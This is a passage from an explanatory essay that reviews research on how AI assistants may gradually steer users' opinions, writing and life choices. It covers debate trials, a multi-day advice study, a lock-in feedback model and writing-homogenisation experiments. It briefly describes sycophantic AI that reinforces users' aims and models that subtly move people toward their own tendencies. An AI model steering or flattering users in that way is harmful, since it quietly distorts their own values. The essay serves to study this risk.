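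This is reassuring about models that might work harder for their own causes, but less so about drift, because a model can recommend something more often without working harder to achieve it. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on donations did match the models' own preferences.

These studies suggest that a model's tendencies are fairly steady within one kind of task but change between tasks. Steadiness within a task is enough to make drift possible, since the chemistry teacher asks much the same kind of question every week. But none of the studies tested which jobs or ways of living a model recommends to people who haven't said what they want.

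### Who gives way in a conversation

People can pick up a bias from an AI. In experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2024), people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and leaned slightly toward sad. An algorithm trained on their answers leaned further toward sad, and new participants who saw its answers began to lean that way too. The direction of influence is clear because the researchers knew the algorithm's bias in advance. However, few people have a settled view about a set of faces, and Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, object that such evidence comes from artificial laboratory tasks.

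When people argue with a chatbot, its position may change more than theirs. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 American adults to each consider one of 50 disputed topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against the participant's view. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had information about the participant's background, personality and opinions. A control group read a statement against their own view and could search the web. The table gives the average change, in either direction, on a five-point scale for the 249 people in the three groups after exclusions.

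| Group | Change in the person's opinion | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Talking with the standard chatbot changed people's opinions by only 0.12 points more than reading the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot typically moved from opposing the participant to a nearly neutral position. Participants noticed that the gap between their position and the chatbot's had narrowed, but they greatly underestimated by how much.

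Opinions in all three groups changed by most of a point, although the result is often summarised as people not changing their minds. The trial shows that a conversation added little to a written argument. The measure of change ignores direction, so it also counts people who became surer of their original view. In 22 of the 84 conversations with the standard chatbot, the gap between the person and the chatbot closed mainly because the person's opinion changed.

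The researchers assigned the chatbot's position, so the trial does not test whether people move toward a model's own tendencies. It also leaves out the effect of repeated use. A chatbot without memory returns to its usual position in the next conversation, but the person keeps whatever change she has made. If the teacher talks an assistant out of recommending management on Monday, it may recommend management again on Tuesday. She could win most of these arguments and still drift toward its position if her small concessions all went the same way and lasted.

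### Five days of advice

Few experiments follow people beyond one session. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The AI had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third.

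All three groups warmed to the AI. With each session, participants felt about 0.15 points closer to it and rated it about 0.14 points more competent and more useful. They also became more willing to take its advice, by about 0.08 points per session, or roughly 0.3 points between the first day and the last. These changes are small, and personalisation did not speed up the gains in closeness, perceived competence or perceived usefulness. On the first day, people with a personalised AI were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain version, but the questionnaire group made up some of the difference in later sessions.

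After the five days, participants found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and especially to tell them intimate things. People in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those in the questionnaire group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI drawing on survey data may seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

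Every group used an AI, so the trial cannot show how people would have changed over five days without one. It also did not record what participants wanted from their relationships. Its results concern conditions that would make drift easier, since someone who takes more of an AI's advice and asks fewer friends is more exposed to the AI's tendencies and gets fewer corrections from elsewhere. The three-week trial of sycophantic AI found a similar change in whom people were willing to consult.

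Repeated influence could also build up through a person's circumstances. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people who act on distorted beliefs or values end up in situations that reflect those distortions. Suppose the teacher takes a management post because an assistant made job titles seem important. Her new colleagues, her salary and the jobs recruiters offer her next will all follow from that choice, and may keep her in management even if she never uses the assistant again. A trial lasting days or weeks would miss this, because few people change jobs in that time.

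### When users' views come back to them

Models can also move toward people, because companies train new models partly on what people write and prefer. A model may then pick up its users' views and repeat them back with added authority. Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this feedback loop.

In the model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own observations, which are noisy but accurate on average. The AI combines the users' estimates and reports the result to everyone, and each user combines that report with her own observations. She mistakenly treats the report as independent evidence, even though it already includes her own earlier estimate.

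Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's estimate, and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each trip around the loop multiplies the confidence behind old estimates by

(*N* − 1) *λ*₁ *λ*₂

If this number is above 1, old evidence gains weight faster than new observations arrive, so early errors persist. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group's estimates then do not converge on the truth, and in their simulations the group became confident of a false value. If the number is 1 or less, the estimates converge on the truth. With 100 users, weights of 0.2 in both directions give 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, while weights of 0.05 give 0.25.

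The weights may shrink as the group grows, so having millions of users may not make the threshold easy for an AI to cross. In the paper's comparison, a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. The users in the model also never speak to one another.

This lock-in differs from drift because the AI in the model has no tendencies of its own. It only passes on what users believe, so the error everyone ends up with began among the users. The model also concerns a fact with a right answer, and it would need changes before it could apply to goals, which may have no true value to recover.

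Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as population decline, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four subjects, the group converged on an opinion near one extreme. But the authority was also GPT-4.1 Nano, and the simulated people had instructions to consult it and update their views, so the model's own tendencies may explain the result as much as the loop does.

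Their evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 users had over a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

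The researchers then looked for sudden bends in the trend on the days when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on that day suggests the switch contributed to it. On their main measure, variety turned downward at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, the results on all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

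Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version could, for example, attract different questions because it is better at some tasks. The study measured which concepts people wrote about, and a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that people agreed more about them or wanted more similar things.

### Writing that grows more alike

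Experiments on writing show more directly that a shared model can make people's work more similar. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more than stories by people who worked alone. Each writer had a reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety appeared only when the researchers compared the stories.

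Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) compared 118 people in India and the United States who wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, Indian participants' writing moved toward American styles. This result is closer to drift than the story experiment's, because the two groups' writing became more alike, mostly because the Indian participants' writing changed.

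Both experiments found convergence in the text, which may not reflect convergence in the writers' goals. Two people can take the same plot from GPT-4 and want different things from their stories, one to amuse her children and the other to win a prize. An Indian writer who accepts a phrase that suits American readers may care about the festival as much as before. The biased autocomplete experiments suggest that writing with AI can also change opinions, but they tested slanted suggestions and measured attitudes, not goals.

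### When composites compete

A society's work could move away from people's values even if few individuals drift. *Who's in Charge?* adds this possibility to the theory of gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025. In that theory, AI systems displace people from roles in the economy and culture, and people gradually lose the ability to keep those institutions in line with their values. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people will probably compete with human-AI composites before they compete with autonomous AI. If the composites' output systematically departs from the values people would express without AI, but the composites still win because they are faster or more capable, more and more important work will depart from human values.

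Selection could move a whole population toward the model. Suppose one in ten publishers of school textbooks writes with AI, and their sales grow 20 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. After 20 years, they will have about 81 per cent of the market. If their books give slightly more space to whatever the model tends to emphasise, most pupils will learn from books with that emphasis, even if no author or teacher has changed her mind.

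The argument first requires that composites outcompete people working alone, and there is some evidence of this in science. A study of 41 million papers, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that researchers studied shrank by almost 5 per cent where they used AI. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so the tools probably don't explain all of their success. Most of the AI in the study was software for analysing data, not chat assistants. The range of topics may have shrunk because scientists moved to those with plenty of data, which would change what they study but not necessarily what they hope to achieve.

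The argument also requires systematic departures from people's values, not just occasional errors in different directions, and the evidence for these is thin. The Indian participants' essays are one example of a consistent shift, but in style. Records of real conversations contain few signs that people acted against their own values, but those records would miss most of the cases that matter. Much paid work, such as reconciling accounts, also involves few values that could be distorted.

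Even if both premises hold, composites compete with one another as well as with people working alone. A publisher whose authors check every chapter against their own aims uses the same AI as its careless rivals, so selection favours the careless only if checking costs more than it earns. Suppose careful and careless publishers each start with half the market, and checking slows the careful ones' growth by 2 per cent a year relative to the others. After 20 years, the careful publishers will still have about 40 per cent. If schools notice and prefer the checked books, careful publishers may gain market share instead. The danger is greatest where buyers can judge speed and price but not whether the work reflects its authors' values.

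### Many models, personalisation and pushing back

Competition between AI companies could limit convergence, but only if their models differ enough to move users in different directions. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more similar as the models became more capable, and suggested that overlapping training data is the cause. On US policy questions, most of the models they tested clustered together politically. If such similarities extend to advice, someone who asks three assistants may be steered in much the same direction by each and mistake this for independent agreement.

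Models' leanings are similar but not identical. On the more subjective comparisons between countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that a French, a Chinese and an American model all leaned toward the Global South, although earlier work on another American model had found the opposite. Using a second assistant therefore gives some protection, but less than the number of assistants on the market suggests.

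Personalisation should also make users less alike, since each person's assistant adapts to her. Qiu and colleagues reply that it only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their formula suggests that the small ones lock in less easily. With a single user, *N* − 1 is 1, so *λ*₁*λ*₂ must exceed 1, and either the user or the AI has to trust the other's view more than its own. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough. But a personalised assistant may give its one user a lot of weight. In the debates about disputed topics, the personalised chatbot yielded more than the standard one. This protects a person from drifting toward the model but, like sycophancy, can reinforce her existing aims.

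Users can also resist. The chatbots that Jiang and colleagues tested shifted position after about 40 per cent of the messages in which a participant used a logical argument, an emotional appeal or a personal story. A user who objects will often change the chatbot's position, at least for the rest of the conversation. But she first has to notice the influence, which is difficult when it is one more reasonable requirement in a long plan.

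In the lock-in model, users can protect themselves by trusting the AI less and relying more on their own observations. Halving their trust, *λ*₂, halves the number that determines whether errors persist. The chemistry teacher can check a salary figure against job advertisements, but she cannot look up how much her free evenings should matter to her. The closest she could come to observing this herself would be to try the work for a term and see whether she misses those evenings.
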